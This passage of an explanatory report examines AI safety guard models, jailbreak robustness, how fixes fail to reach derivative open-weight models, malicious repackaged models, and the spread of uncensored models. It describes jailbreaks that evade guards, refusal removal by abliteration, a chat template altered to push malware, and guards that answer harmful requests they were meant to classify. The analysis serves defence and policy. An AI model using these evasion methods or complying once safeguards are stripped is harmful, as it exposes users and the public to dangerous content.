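A single passage caused many of the flips, and adding more made only a modest difference. Even randomly chosen passages changed verdicts. The study also included 1,569 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The guards flipped on about 14% of these, but two-thirds of those flips were corrections. Encyclopedia text seems to make guards more likely to judge a request "safe", so they wrongly flag fewer harmless requests but miss more harmful ones.

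Two remedies did little. Raising the larger gpt-oss model's reasoning effort reduced its flips by about 0.5 percentage points for prompts and 1.5 for answers. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced flips in three of the five guards for prompts and in all five for answers. But for four of the five prompt guards, a larger share of the remaining flips changed a right verdict to a wrong one.

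The shop can largely avoid the problem by sending the guard the customer's message without the catalogue pages. This setup was the baseline in the test. The shop would then have to check documents from outside sources separately, since they might contain harmful instructions.

### When the prompts are unfamiliar

Developers train guards on large collections of prompts and often test them on public benchmarks, so a good score may partly reflect familiarity with the prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested this by running ten guards from Meta, Google, IBM and others on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones.

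Accuracy exaggerates the drop for some guards, because 500 of the public prompts were harmless but only ten of the new ones were. A guard that passes almost everything will score much lower on the new prompts even if it is equally good at spotting harm. The right-hand column below, calculated from Young's totals, corrects for this. It gives ranges because the totals don't show how the guards classified the ten harmless prompts.

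| Guard | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful prompts caught, public → new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% → 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% → 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% → 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% → 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% → 19–27% |

The three guards that did best on public prompts caught far fewer of the new ones. Llama Guard 3 and the older Granite Guardian performed about the same on both sets.

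Young suggests that some guards may have seen the public prompts in training but acknowledges that the test can't prove it. The new prompts might also be harder, since Young wrote them in styles expected to get past guards. Whether all of them are harmful is debatable. One printed example asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets), which many readers would consider harmless. With only 145 prompts, the size of the gap is uncertain, but a fall of more than 30 points in three guards is hard to attribute to the small sample alone.

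Two of the ten guards sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. This is dangerous only if the application passes the guard's text to the customer, so an application should discard any guard output that isn't a valid verdict.

A guard's accuracy can also depend on the template. Across seven templates, the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while that of Qwen3Guard-8B varied by one point. A deployer who uses the wrong template may get much less protection than the published scores suggest.

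The same guard may mostly miss harmful content in one test and mostly flag harmless content in another. In Young's test, the two ShieldGemma models passed 94–96% of harmless prompts but caught fewer than half of the harmful ones. In *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guards on reasoning models, the ShieldGemma series flagged harmless content much more often than it missed harm. Llama Guard 3 erred mostly by missing harm in both studies.

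*Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guards in eight domains, such as social media, and found that each did better in some domains than in others. It also found that newer versions of a guard covered more kinds of risk but were not always better at handling the common ones.

### Why one guard's verdict doesn't translate into another's

Llama Guard 3 caught only about a fifth of the 800 harmful public prompts in Young's test, although Meta reports a recall of 94.3% on its own test. One likely reason is that 700 of the 800 prompts came from collections of jailbreaks. Unlike Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 has no category for attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. Young's test may count such an attempt as a missed harm even when it falls outside the rules the guard was trained to apply.

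The table shows where some examples would fit best, judging by the developers' definitions.

| Example | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | SingGuard-NSFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a chemical weapon | Indiscriminate Weapons | Violent | Outside its scope |
| Advice that a dangerous mixture is safe | Specialized Advice | Possibly Suicide & Self-Harm, which includes dangerous activities | Outside its scope |
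| An attempt to override the chatbot's instructions | No category | Jailbreak, for prompts only | Prompt Injection & Jailbreak |
| A personal insult | No category, unless it targets a group characteristic | Unethical Acts | Outside its scope |
| False claims about a historical event | No category | Politically Sensitive Topics, if deliberate and harmful | Outside its scope |

A verdict of "safe" therefore means only that the guard found none of the risks on its own list. SingGuard-NSFA could correctly pass a recipe for toxic gas, because its developers deliberately left violent content to other guards. The shop owner would need to know that before installing it.

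These differences distort comparisons. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* includes an in-house Chinese test on politically sensitive topics, on which Qwen3Guard-8B scored an F1 of 88.6 for prompts and Llama Guard 3 scored 19.8. Llama Guard 3 has no such category and doesn't officially support Chinese, so the result is weak evidence of how well it applies its own rules. Without that test, Qwen3Guard's average lead on Chinese prompts shrinks from about 40 points to 25.

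Researchers often reduce every guard's labels to "safe" and "unsafe" to compare their scores, as *UniGuard* (2026) does, but the guards still apply different rules. In *Baszta*, the Polish tests could count a guard's correct use of its own rule on privacy or elections as a false alarm, because the tests' five categories included neither topic. The paper therefore treats the false-positive rates of guards that cover more categories as upper limits.

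Even people who use the same categories disagree about individual texts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on another open guard, reviews 1,420 of that guard's apparent errors on English benchmarks and concludes that a substantial share were disputes over the labels. Only 3% of the apparent false alarms were labelling mistakes, so nearly all the disputes concerned harm that the guard had supposedly missed. The guard's developers have an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it is a reason not to read much into a benchmark lead of a point or two.

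Meta acknowledges that guards are hard to compare because each follows its own policy and does best on tests that use the same policy. It based 13 of Llama Guard 3's 14 categories on a list from MLCommons, an industry consortium, hoping others would adopt the same standard. Qwen3Guard, which came out more than a year later, uses its own list of categories.

Switching guards therefore takes more work than swapping one program for an equivalent one. Suppose the shop's application shows a poison helpline number whenever Llama Guard 3 returns "Specialized Advice". Qwen3Guard never returns that label, so the number would stop appearing, and the owner might not notice. She would also have to choose a new threshold, and she couldn't compare alarm counts from before and after the switch.

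A written policy is easier to carry over. The shop could move its rules from gpt-oss-safeguard to another guard that accepts plain-language rules, such as Mistral's Shieldstral, although the new guard might apply the same rule differently. Before letting any new guard block messages, the owner can run it in logging mode beside the old one for a few weeks and read the messages that the two classify differently.

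## What happens to safety when a model is copied and altered?

Unlike a runtime guard, a safeguard inside the weights protects the cleaning-products shop only while the shop runs a copy that has the safeguard. Every copy of an open-weight model is a separate file with no working link to the original, and so is any model that someone trains from that copy. Each one keeps the flaws it started with unless someone trains them out, and none receives the developer's later repairs.

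### One fix in a family of models

Suppose a developer releases a chat model, version 1.0. An academic group fine-tunes it to be safer, a contractor fine-tunes it on a shop's catalogue, and a hobbyist makes an uncensored version. Some months later, the developer learns of a jailbreak that gets the model to write a toxic gas recipe as dialogue in a play, and releases version 1.1 to fix it.

```
Chat model 1.0
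├── Safer fine-tune
│   └── Quantized copy
├── Shop's fine-tune (product catalogue)
│   └── Quantized copy, running on the shop's server
├── Uncensored model
│   └── Quantized copies from several redistributors
└── Chat model 1.1 (refuses the play)
```

Only people who download version 1.1 get the fix. The safer fine-tune may already refuse the play, because its makers trained it on other jailbreaks, but they have to test it to find out. If it doesn't refuse, they can repeat their training on version 1.1 or add some plays to their own training examples.

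The shop's model probably still has the flaw. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attack prompts developed on one model worked better against its fine-tunes than prompts developed on unrelated models. For the shop to get the fix, the contractor has to train version 1.1 on the catalogue, check the result and quantize it, and the owner has to install it. If the contractor has lost the training data, the shop's model can have either the fix or the catalogue training, but not both.

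The fix doesn't affect the uncensored model, which will write the recipe without any play. If the hobbyist alters version 1.1 in the same way, the new refusals will probably disappear too.

The work needed to fix a derivative depends on how it was made. A redistributor can quantize version 1.1 without any training. The owner of an adapter can try loading it on top of version 1.1, though it may work less well there. A full fine-tune needs a new training run, and someone who made a merge may have to wait for fixes to several parents. Ordinary software often handles this automatically, because a program can list the components it depends on and fetch repaired versions. A model's page on Hugging Face may name its parent, but updating the parent does not change the child's weights.

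*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, the study of 1.86 million models on the hub, found lines of descent nearly 40 generations deep, so some fixes would have to pass through many generations to reach the newest models. In many families, though, most models descend directly from one popular parent.

### Licences and model cards

A fix to one model doesn't automatically reach the models derived from it, so deployers depend on the information that comes with each model. The same study examined how that information changes from parent to child. It compared the hub's record for each model, which lists details such as task, languages and licence. It converted each record into word frequencies, giving rarer words more weight, and measured how closely these frequencies matched.

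Records describing models from the same family were more similar than those of models picked at random. The records of two fine-tunes of the same parent also resembled each other more than either resembled the parent's. If people changed the records at random, each fine-tune's record would be closer to the parent's, because two sets of changes separate the fine-tunes from each other and only one separates each from the parent. People who fine-tune models therefore seem to make similar changes to the records. The study did not test how the models behave, so it is no evidence that fine-tunes keep their parents' refusals.

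The licence changed in about 15% of 320,065 pairs of a parent model and its derivative, usually to a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include the agreement, and it forbids uses such as generating sexually explicit content. When a Gemma derivative has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such provisions.

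A new licence label doesn't cancel Google's terms, and the study notes that some of these changes may violate them. But a deployer who reads only the derived model's page may never learn that the restrictions exist. The restrictions are already a weak safeguard because a licence can't stop anyone from running a file, and they are even weaker when well-meaning users don't know about them.

Model cards also get shorter. When both parent and child have a card, the parent's is about twice as long on average, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Such phrases appear on fine-tunes and adapters but not on merges or quantized copies, so the study suggests that they come from training software.

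Automatically generated text is unlikely to repeat a parent's warning about a jailbreak or its advice to run a guard, though the study did not count safety notes, and a shorter card may leave out only test results. Han and Takahashi's check of model cards suggests that safety notes are rare. If the developer in the example adds a warning to the card for version 1.0, the shop's owner will probably miss it unless she goes back to the parent's card.

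### Copies that hide something

A copied model card can also mislead users. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer described a counterfeit of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information from text. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), someone copied the genuine model card almost word for word and added a program that stole passwords and other data from Windows computers. Hugging Face disabled the page after it reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. Investigators suspect the attackers inflated the download count to make the page look trustworthy.

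Privacy Filter is a protective tool, so the people this counterfeit deceived were probably trying to be careful. Someone considering a mitigation from an unfamiliar author has even less evidence to judge it by, because there is no well-known original to compare it with.

A repackaged model can also work normally and still be dangerous. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) describes a scan of 3.27 million public repositories in which Düzgün, a security specialist, found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads in total. In one campaign, attackers hid malware in a compressed model's file and altered its chat template, the fixed text that frames each conversation, so that the model urged users to run the malware. The weights were unchanged, so testing them alone would not have detected the attack.

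Five cases in more than three million repositories is a tiny share, though the scan may have missed some. Düzgün has also published a free tool that checks such files and templates without running the model and can produce a clean copy with the original weights.

### Working out which model came from which

A model's author has to find the models derived from it before warning their developers or offering them a patch. Hugging Face lets people name a model's parent, but Ogawa and colleagues point out that this is optional and unverified. Even without bad intentions, a developer may leave the field empty or re-upload another person's model without naming its source.

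Two methods from 2026 try to recover the missing links. Ogawa and colleagues use the fact that fine-tuning raises the probability a model gives to its training examples, and that later descendants tend to inherit the increase. For each task τ, such as answering questions about a catalogue, they calculate:

δ_τ(f → m) = average of [S_m(x, y) − S_f(x, y)] over the examples for τ

- f is a possible parent and m is a possible child.
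- x is a prompt and y is its example answer.
- S_m(x, y) is the average log-probability, per token, that model m gives to that answer. A number closer to zero means a better fit.

Suppose the family has a base model and two fine-tunes, A and B, with these average scores:

| Model | Catalogue examples | French examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| A | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| B | −1.2 | −1.3 |

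Both scores rise from the base model to B, which suggests two rounds of training. Only the French score rises from A to B, so A is probably B's parent. B is unlikely to be A's parent, because the French score would have to fall. The method scores every possible pair this way and then finds the tree with the highest total.

Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 small trees they had built. It identified the right parent 74% of the time when they used the actual training examples. Random guessing would succeed about 17% of the time for a tree of seven models. The method needs the probabilities but not the weights, and the tester must know the original model and every task in the family's history. It also assumes that the set includes every model and that nobody has merged any, which makes it hard to use on a public hub.

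*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares the weights instead. Given two models known to be parent and child, it uses a third relative to decide which came first. The changes that lead from a parent to two different children point in nearly unrelated directions. The changes that lead from one child to its parent and to its sibling point in similar directions, because both begin by undoing that child's own training. If the two children's changes are equally large and at right angles, the cosine similarity is 0 when measured from the parent and about 0.71 when measured from the child. The model with the lower similarity is therefore the likely parent.

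This method gave the right order in 95.3% of the decisions on 176 models from 16 families. The models came from more than 80 organisations on Hugging Face, so the test is more realistic than one on model trees that researchers built themselves. But the team took the correct answers from Hugging Face's records, which are the self-reports that the method is supposed to check.

Methods like these could help a safety patch's developer find models the patch might fit, but the developer would still have to reach each model's owner.

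### How uncensored models spread

10a Labs, a company that studies misuse of AI, examined uncensored models and their compressed copies on Hugging Face. Its researchers searched the site for 55 keywords, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. This gave them 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026. They used GPT-5 to sort these and discard false matches, which left 12,360 items. These included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies for each original.

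The originals come from at least 1,055 accounts, and 61% of these accounts published only one. Redistribution is much more concentrated, and three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The largest takes public requests and has about 3,000 discussion threads. Redistributors also copy some producers' work far more than others'. For example, other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals.

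Copies make uncensored models hard to remove, because deleting an original doesn't affect them. One of the three big redistributors and its 936 compressed models disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data. 10a Labs says further copies of these models persist elsewhere, but it doesn't say how many.

Production also sped up after a tool released in late 2025 automated the removal of refusals, which used to require some knowledge of a model's internals. Producers made about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the tool and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The tool accounted for a little over half of the later output. The remaining models, roughly 150 a month, still exceeded the earlier monthly total, so automation may not explain the whole increase. However, some makers may have used the tool without mentioning it, since 21%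 of the originals give no sign of the method.

The researchers then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of these, cybersecurity tools 16%, and document processing tools another 16%. GPT-5 classified 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, a category that includes tools for hacking and fraud. It classified the rest as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

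These percentages are rough because GPT-5 classified each item once and nobody compared its answers with human judgements. The malicious class also includes applications for content that depends on the absence of safeguards, so it covers more than crime. The number of applications is also a poor measure of the number of users. Together, the 1,643 applications have about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, or seven each on average.

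### Does easy installation matter more than supply?

The most useful finding for other kinds of model is that developers often build on models from Ollama, a program that downloads a model from its own library and runs it on the user's computer with a single command. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%. 30% of the applications use one family of uncensored models, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to the family's place in Ollama's library.

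Developers created about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before the surge in new uncensored models, and coincided with improvements to Ollama. 10a Labs concludes that the number of applications tracks ease of deployment more closely than it tracks the number of models uploaded.

The timing makes it unlikely that the surge in uploads started the rise, but the evidence that Ollama caused it is weaker. Better open-weight models and AI coding tools also arrived during this period, and either could have led people to build more applications. A comparison with ordinary applications is also missing. If 43% of all programs that run models locally mention Ollama, the figure reflects Ollama's popularity and has little to do with uncensored models.

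The same pattern may hold for safer models, but this is an inference because the study covers only uncensored ones. The shop needs a file that fits its computer and a simple way to start it, whether the model is safer or uncensored. If the makers of a safer fine-tune publish only full-size weights, most small deployers will probably never run it. Some redistributors could help, because they convert models of every kind. One of the three largest has published more than 26,000 models, and only 364 of them are in 10a Labs' count of uncensored copies.

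Uncensored and safer models differ in demand. People who want an uncensored model have a reason to search for another version because the original doesn't give them what they want. The shop's owner has less reason to search, since the original installs with one command and already refuses most blunt requests. Redistributors who work from requests will also convert few safer models if few people ask for them. Easy installation therefore probably helps safer models, but it is unlikely to be enough. Someone could test this by adding a random half of a set of similar safer fine-tunes to a library like Ollama's, then counting the applications that use each fine-tune in the set six months later.

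### The argument over removing refusals

Counts of uncensored models depend on which models are included. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to a May 2026 NPR report published by WXXI News as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Abliteration removes refusals by editing a model's weights directly. The 10a Labs total is higher because it also includes compressed copies and models uncensored by other methods.

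Models called "uncensored" don't always comply. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the automated tool, told NPR that AI models are tools for finding and processing information, much like search engines. He said criminals will use them as they use other tools. He objects to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable, which he thinks stifles intellectual life. He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

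This objection is about who sets the limits, and it is somewhat persuasive even to people who want limits. For instance, Huawei's "safe" version of R1 avoids politically sensitive topics. But the objection could support models that refuse different requests as well as models that refuse none.

A more practical argument for models without guardrails is that they are useful in security work. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they can help catch criminals and support cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre, said police could use them to simulate attacks.

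In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that co-founder Thomas Wolf said the safety restrictions of closed models stopped the company from analysing the attack. The company turned to an open model, which it could adapt and run on its own machines. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) identifies the model as GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The episode is good evidence that defenders need models whose limits they can adjust, but weaker evidence that everyone should be able to download a model with no limits.

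Critics worry most about people who could not have removed a model's refusals themselves. NPR describes a post in a pro-ISIS chat room by someone who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack. It also describes a cybercrime forum where one user recommended Weidmann's tool to another who wanted help with scam calls. Hunter is more troubled by the cheerful tone of some of these models, which may encourage an isolated person to go further. NPR calls the evidence of use anecdotal. Better evidence will be hard to get because people run the models on their own computers, where developers can't see what they ask.

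Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but says in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that mass distribution of ready-made versions is different. He also grants that such models help defenders investigate vulnerabilities, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), which summarizes the same article. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release.

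Andrew Arditi, whose research helped to establish how abliteration works, says he feels torn. He wants researchers to look for a way to let users customise a model without removing nearly all of its safeguards. A runtime guard with a written policy already does something similar for applications, since a security firm and a shop can run the same model under different rules. It can't settle the dispute over downloads, because anyone can run a downloaded model without the guard.

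### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face's content policy bans material designed to disrupt systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and material that attempts to generate malicious code, according to the text recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The policy also lets the company act case by case on content outside its listed categories. It does not ban models merely because they never refuse requests. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* makes consent central, which helps more in judging a sexual image of a real person than in judging a text model that never refuses requests.

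The company therefore has to decide whether each uncensored model is a general tool or one designed for attacks. Stokel-Walker, writing for the news site Transformer on 11 November 2026, found the results hard to explain. In July, more than 6,500 models on the hub had tags indicating missing safeguards. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Another uncensored GLM-5.3 from the same account remained, though users must accept conditions before downloading it. Models from other accounts also remained, including one whose makers say it was built for offensive cybersecurity and claim they tested it on producing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

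The name may have made the difference, since it made the intended use obvious. If so, an uploader could get round the rule by giving the same weights a blander name. Stokel-Walker reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its safeguards.

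Anyone can report a model on Hugging Face, and the site's *Moderation* page explains that a report opens a public discussion. The discussion lets others add evidence, but it may also draw attention to the model before Hugging Face acts. Other hubs also don't have to remove a model that one hub has deleted. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found in 2025 that users had uploaded image models to Hugging Face after another hub, Civitai, deleted them.

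10a Labs suggests that action against a few large redistributors would affect more copies than action against the many people who make the originals. That follows from its figures, at least until other accounts take over the redistribution. Such action could also limit the spread of safer fine-tunes, which may depend on the same redistributors.

Open platforms could also limit publication to verified members, mainly to protect their own servers from attack, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, says the hub has to be permissive and fears that repeated attacks will force open platforms to become less open. Independent researchers and hobbyists would then find it harder to take part, including those who want to publish a safer model.

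## How many people use the published mitigations?

When an independent researcher publishes a safer model or guard on Hugging Face, its page shows a monthly download count. This count is the easiest evidence of adoption to find, but it measures file requests, which are only loosely related to the number of people who use the mitigation.

### What counts as a download

Because a model's page can hold dozens of files, Hugging Face counts requests for only some of them, which its *Models Download Stats* calls query files. The default is config.json, a small file that describes the model's structure. Every request for a query file adds one download, whether it comes from a person or a program. This includes HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching it. A program can therefore add a download every time it starts, just by checking whether its stored copy is up to date.

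Automated jobs can greatly inflate the download count. If the shop that sells cleaning products downloads a guard once and runs it on its server for a year, it adds one download. A software company that tests its product every hour on a fresh virtual machine, fetching the same guard each time, adds 720 downloads a month, though these tests protect no customers.

For datasets, Hugging Face counts everything that one IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) downloads within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Its rules for counting model downloads don't mention combining them this way.

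Download counts for small, old models give some idea of how many downloads may be automated. In June 2026, a Hugging Face listing showed 1.92 million monthly downloads for TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat. Few people would choose it for a chatbot in 2026, but its small size makes it convenient for software tests, so much of that total is probably automated.

In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, a post for Hugging Face's Data for Research group, yjernite recommends that researchers allow for the count's variability when they present findings. The post lists several causes of noise, including local caches, VPNs, and virtual machines whose addresses keep changing. Hugging Face may also remove spam downloads after the fact. That could explain why all-time totals sometimes fell from one day to the next, as a user reported in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for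 multiple public models*.

Programs that run models on laptops often use a compressed format called GGUF, and the hub counts every GGUF file downloaded. Someone who copies a whole page with ten compressed versions adds ten downloads, although Hugging Face says most users fetch only one. A model that people use can also show zero downloads. Another forum thread, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, explains that a custom program may fetch only the weights and skip the query file.

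Safety patches are especially hard to count. A patch is useless without its parent model, so installing one may also add a download to the parent's count. yjernite notes that the hub counts downloads differently if the author packages the patch and the parent together on one page.

### Use that never reaches the count

Each copy of a model has its own download count. For example, the account scikit-plots re-uploaded OpenAI's guard model *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, and the copy had 15 monthly downloads that aren't included in the original's total. That number is trivial, but downloads of a large redistributor's copies could easily exceed the original's.

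Other platforms count downloads separately. The *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page on LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer, showed 8,200 downloads in late August 2026. Adding these to Hugging Face's figures could count some downloads twice, because an account devoted to LM Studio also publishes repackaged models on Hugging Face.

Hosted services are a bigger gap in the download counts. Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page offers the same guard through its cloud platform, and NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page does the same for Llama Guard 4. Customers send text to a copy that the company already runs, so thousands of deployers could use a guard this way without adding any downloads on the hub.

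Download counts also miss nearly all offline use. If a company downloaded a guard once, copied it to an internal server and installed it in 50 branches that have no connection to Hugging Face, the hub would record one download.

### From a download to less harm

A download shows only that a person or program requested a file. Installation means the mitigation runs somewhere, possibly on a researcher's computer. *TRACE* and *Poly-Guard*, for instance, tested many guards without protecting any customers. In production, real users' messages pass through the guard, but it reduces harm only if it stops answers the chat model would otherwise have given.

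A rough formula for the number of harmful answers a guard prevents is:

prevented answers = n × π × u × r

- n is the number of messages the guard checks.
- π is the share of those messages that are harmful requests.
- u is the share of the harmful requests that the chat model would answer without a guard.
- r is the share of those that the guard catches.

If the shop gets 200 messages a day, n is 73,000 a year. Suppose one message in 1,000 is a harmful request, the chat model would answer 20% of these, and the guard catches 90% of those. The guard then prevents about 13 harmful answers a year (73,000 × 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.9). The real reduction in harm is smaller, since some customers would have found the recipe elsewhere or never used it.

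The formula doesn't include the number of downloads. The shop prevents 13 harmful answers with one download, while the company with the hourly test prevents none with 720 downloads a month. A guard also prevents few harmful answers if the chat model already refuses nearly all harmful requests, because u is close to zero.

### Monthly downloads of guards, fine-tunes and their parents

The table below compares downloads in the month before each date. The figures come from the developers' own pages, including those for Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* and RealAI's *RealSafe-R1-8B* and *RealSafe-R1-14B*, and from listings on Hugging Face, which rounds most of the larger numbers.

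| Model | Kind | Date | Monthly downloads | Page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **gpt-oss family** | | | | |
| gpt-oss-20b | Parent | 14 April 2026 | 7,350,000 | OpenAI |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Guard | 14 April 2026 | 42,900 | OpenAI |
| gpt-oss-20b, huihui-ai's version | Uncensored | 15 April 2026 | 28,700 | Hugging Face |
| gpt-oss-20b, DavidAU's "abliterated" version | Uncensored | 9 June 2026 | 25,300 | Hugging Face |
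| gpt-oss-20b, DavidAU's "Heretic" version | Uncensored | 11 June 2026 | 22,900 | Hugging Face |
| gpt-oss-120b | Parent | 14 April 2026 | 4,340,000 | OpenAI |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Guard | 14 April 2026 | 50,400 | OpenAI |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Guard | 24 August 2026 | 5,595 | OpenAI |
| **Distilled R1 models** | | | | |
| RealSafe-R1-8B | Safer fine-tune | 23 April 2025 | 23 | RealAI |
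| Distilled 8B, huihui-ai's version | Uncensored | 14 March 2025 | 4,430 | Hugging Face |
| RealSafe-R1-14B | Safer fine-tune | 19 April 2025 | 13 | RealAI |
| Distilled 14B, huihui-ai's version | Uncensored | 14 March 2025 | 3,820 | Hugging Face |
| Distilled 32B, huihui-ai's version | Uncensored | 28 April 2025 | 2,640 | Hugging Face |
| Distilled 32B, huihui-ai's version | Uncensored | 3 June 2026 | 84,300 | Hugging Face |
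| **Other guards** | | | | |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard | 3 June 2026 | 154,991 | Meta |
| Prompt Guard | Guard against prompt attacks | 19 June 2026 | 1,030,000 | Hugging Face |

In April 2026, gpt-oss-20b had about 171 downloads for each download of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. For the 120b models, the ratio was about 86 to one. These ratios don't show how many gpt-oss users run a guard, because a deployer can protect gpt-oss with Llama Guard or use gpt-oss-safeguard to protect a different model.

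The 20b guard had 42,900 downloads, about 1.5 times as many as huihui-ai's uncensored version of the parent model. But downloads of uncensored versions are split among several copies. If the two DavidAU copies were about as popular in April as in June, the three uncensored copies together had about 77,000 downloads.

A single month's download count is unreliable, though. The 120b guard's count fell by 89% between April and August. Over a longer period, the count for the uncensored 32B model rose 32-fold, although its maker had last updated it in February 2025. In June 2026, one of DavidAU's uncensored Qwen3.6 models fell from 679,000 monthly downloads to 628,000 in five days, according to Hugging Face listings from the start and end of that period. One heavy automated user could cause swings like these, and so could a change in how Hugging Face filters its counts.

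Comparing counts from different months can therefore change the result greatly. For example, comparing the 120b guard's August count with its parent's April count would change the ratio from 86 to one to about 776 to one.

Comparing download counts for models built on different base models is just as risky. Hugging Face listed 2.77 million downloads for an uncensored version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in early June 2026, about 18 times as many as for Llama Guard 4. But the Qwen version is a recent chat model, so some users may have chosen it for its capabilities without caring about refusals.

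Prompt Guard's million downloads are the best sign in the table that people use guards. It has only a fraction of Llama Guard 4's 12 billion weights, so it takes little compute to run beside another model or in an automated test. TinyLlama has similar download numbers in the same listing. It is unclear from the count which of the two uses accounts for more of Prompt Guard's downloads.

Llama Guard 4's download count is unusual because Meta requires visitors to log in and give their full legal name, date of birth and organisation before downloading it. That probably puts off casual visitors, but someone with access can still download the guard repeatedly for automated jobs.

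All the guards in the table come from OpenAI or Meta, so their counts are weak evidence of how well a guard from an unknown publisher would do. According to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, 50 publishers account for about 80% of all downloads from the hub. Its analysis is based on the assumption that the most downloaded models are the ones people really use, but automated downloads make this less certain.

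### Safer and uncensored versions of the same model

RealSafe-R1 is more relevant to community mitigations because outsiders made it to replace DeepSeek's distilled models. The uncensored 8B model had 4,430 monthly downloads, while RealSafe-R1-8B had 23. The uncensored 14B model had 3,820, while RealSafe-R1-14B had 13.

Much of this gap is due to timing. RealAI's pages suggest that the company finished uploading the collection only nine days before the 8B count and five days before the 14B count, while the uncensored models had been available for at least 26 days. If RealSafe-R1 kept its early pace, each model would get just under 80 downloads in 30 days. The uncensored models would still have about 50 to 60 times as many downloads.

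That adjustment is rough, because 13 downloads over five days is a tiny sample. The uncensored counts are also from a month earlier, when R1 was newer and probably attracted more interest. RealSafe-R1 competed with many other derivatives of the same parent models. The hub listed 68 fine-tunes of the distilled 8B model and 45 of the 14B model. The direction of the difference is fairly clear, but the exact ratio is unreliable. The comparison also doesn't cover RealSafe-R1's downloads after its first two weeks.

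A comparison with fewer of these problems is possible on Ollama, the program that installs a model with a single command, whose library shows cumulative downloads, called pulls. The account huihui_ai mostly publishes uncensored models, but it also published CensorTune, a version of Qwen2.5 that refuses more. Its maker trained it on 622 harmful instructions and says the model learned to reject them.

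On Ollama's *huihui_ai* page, CensorTune had 193 pulls, while the same account's uncensored Qwen2.5 had 39,400, about 204 times as many. Both models belong to the same parent family, were last updated about 11 months earlier, and can be installed with one command. This is the best evidence so far that making a safer model easy to install doesn't guarantee people will want it.

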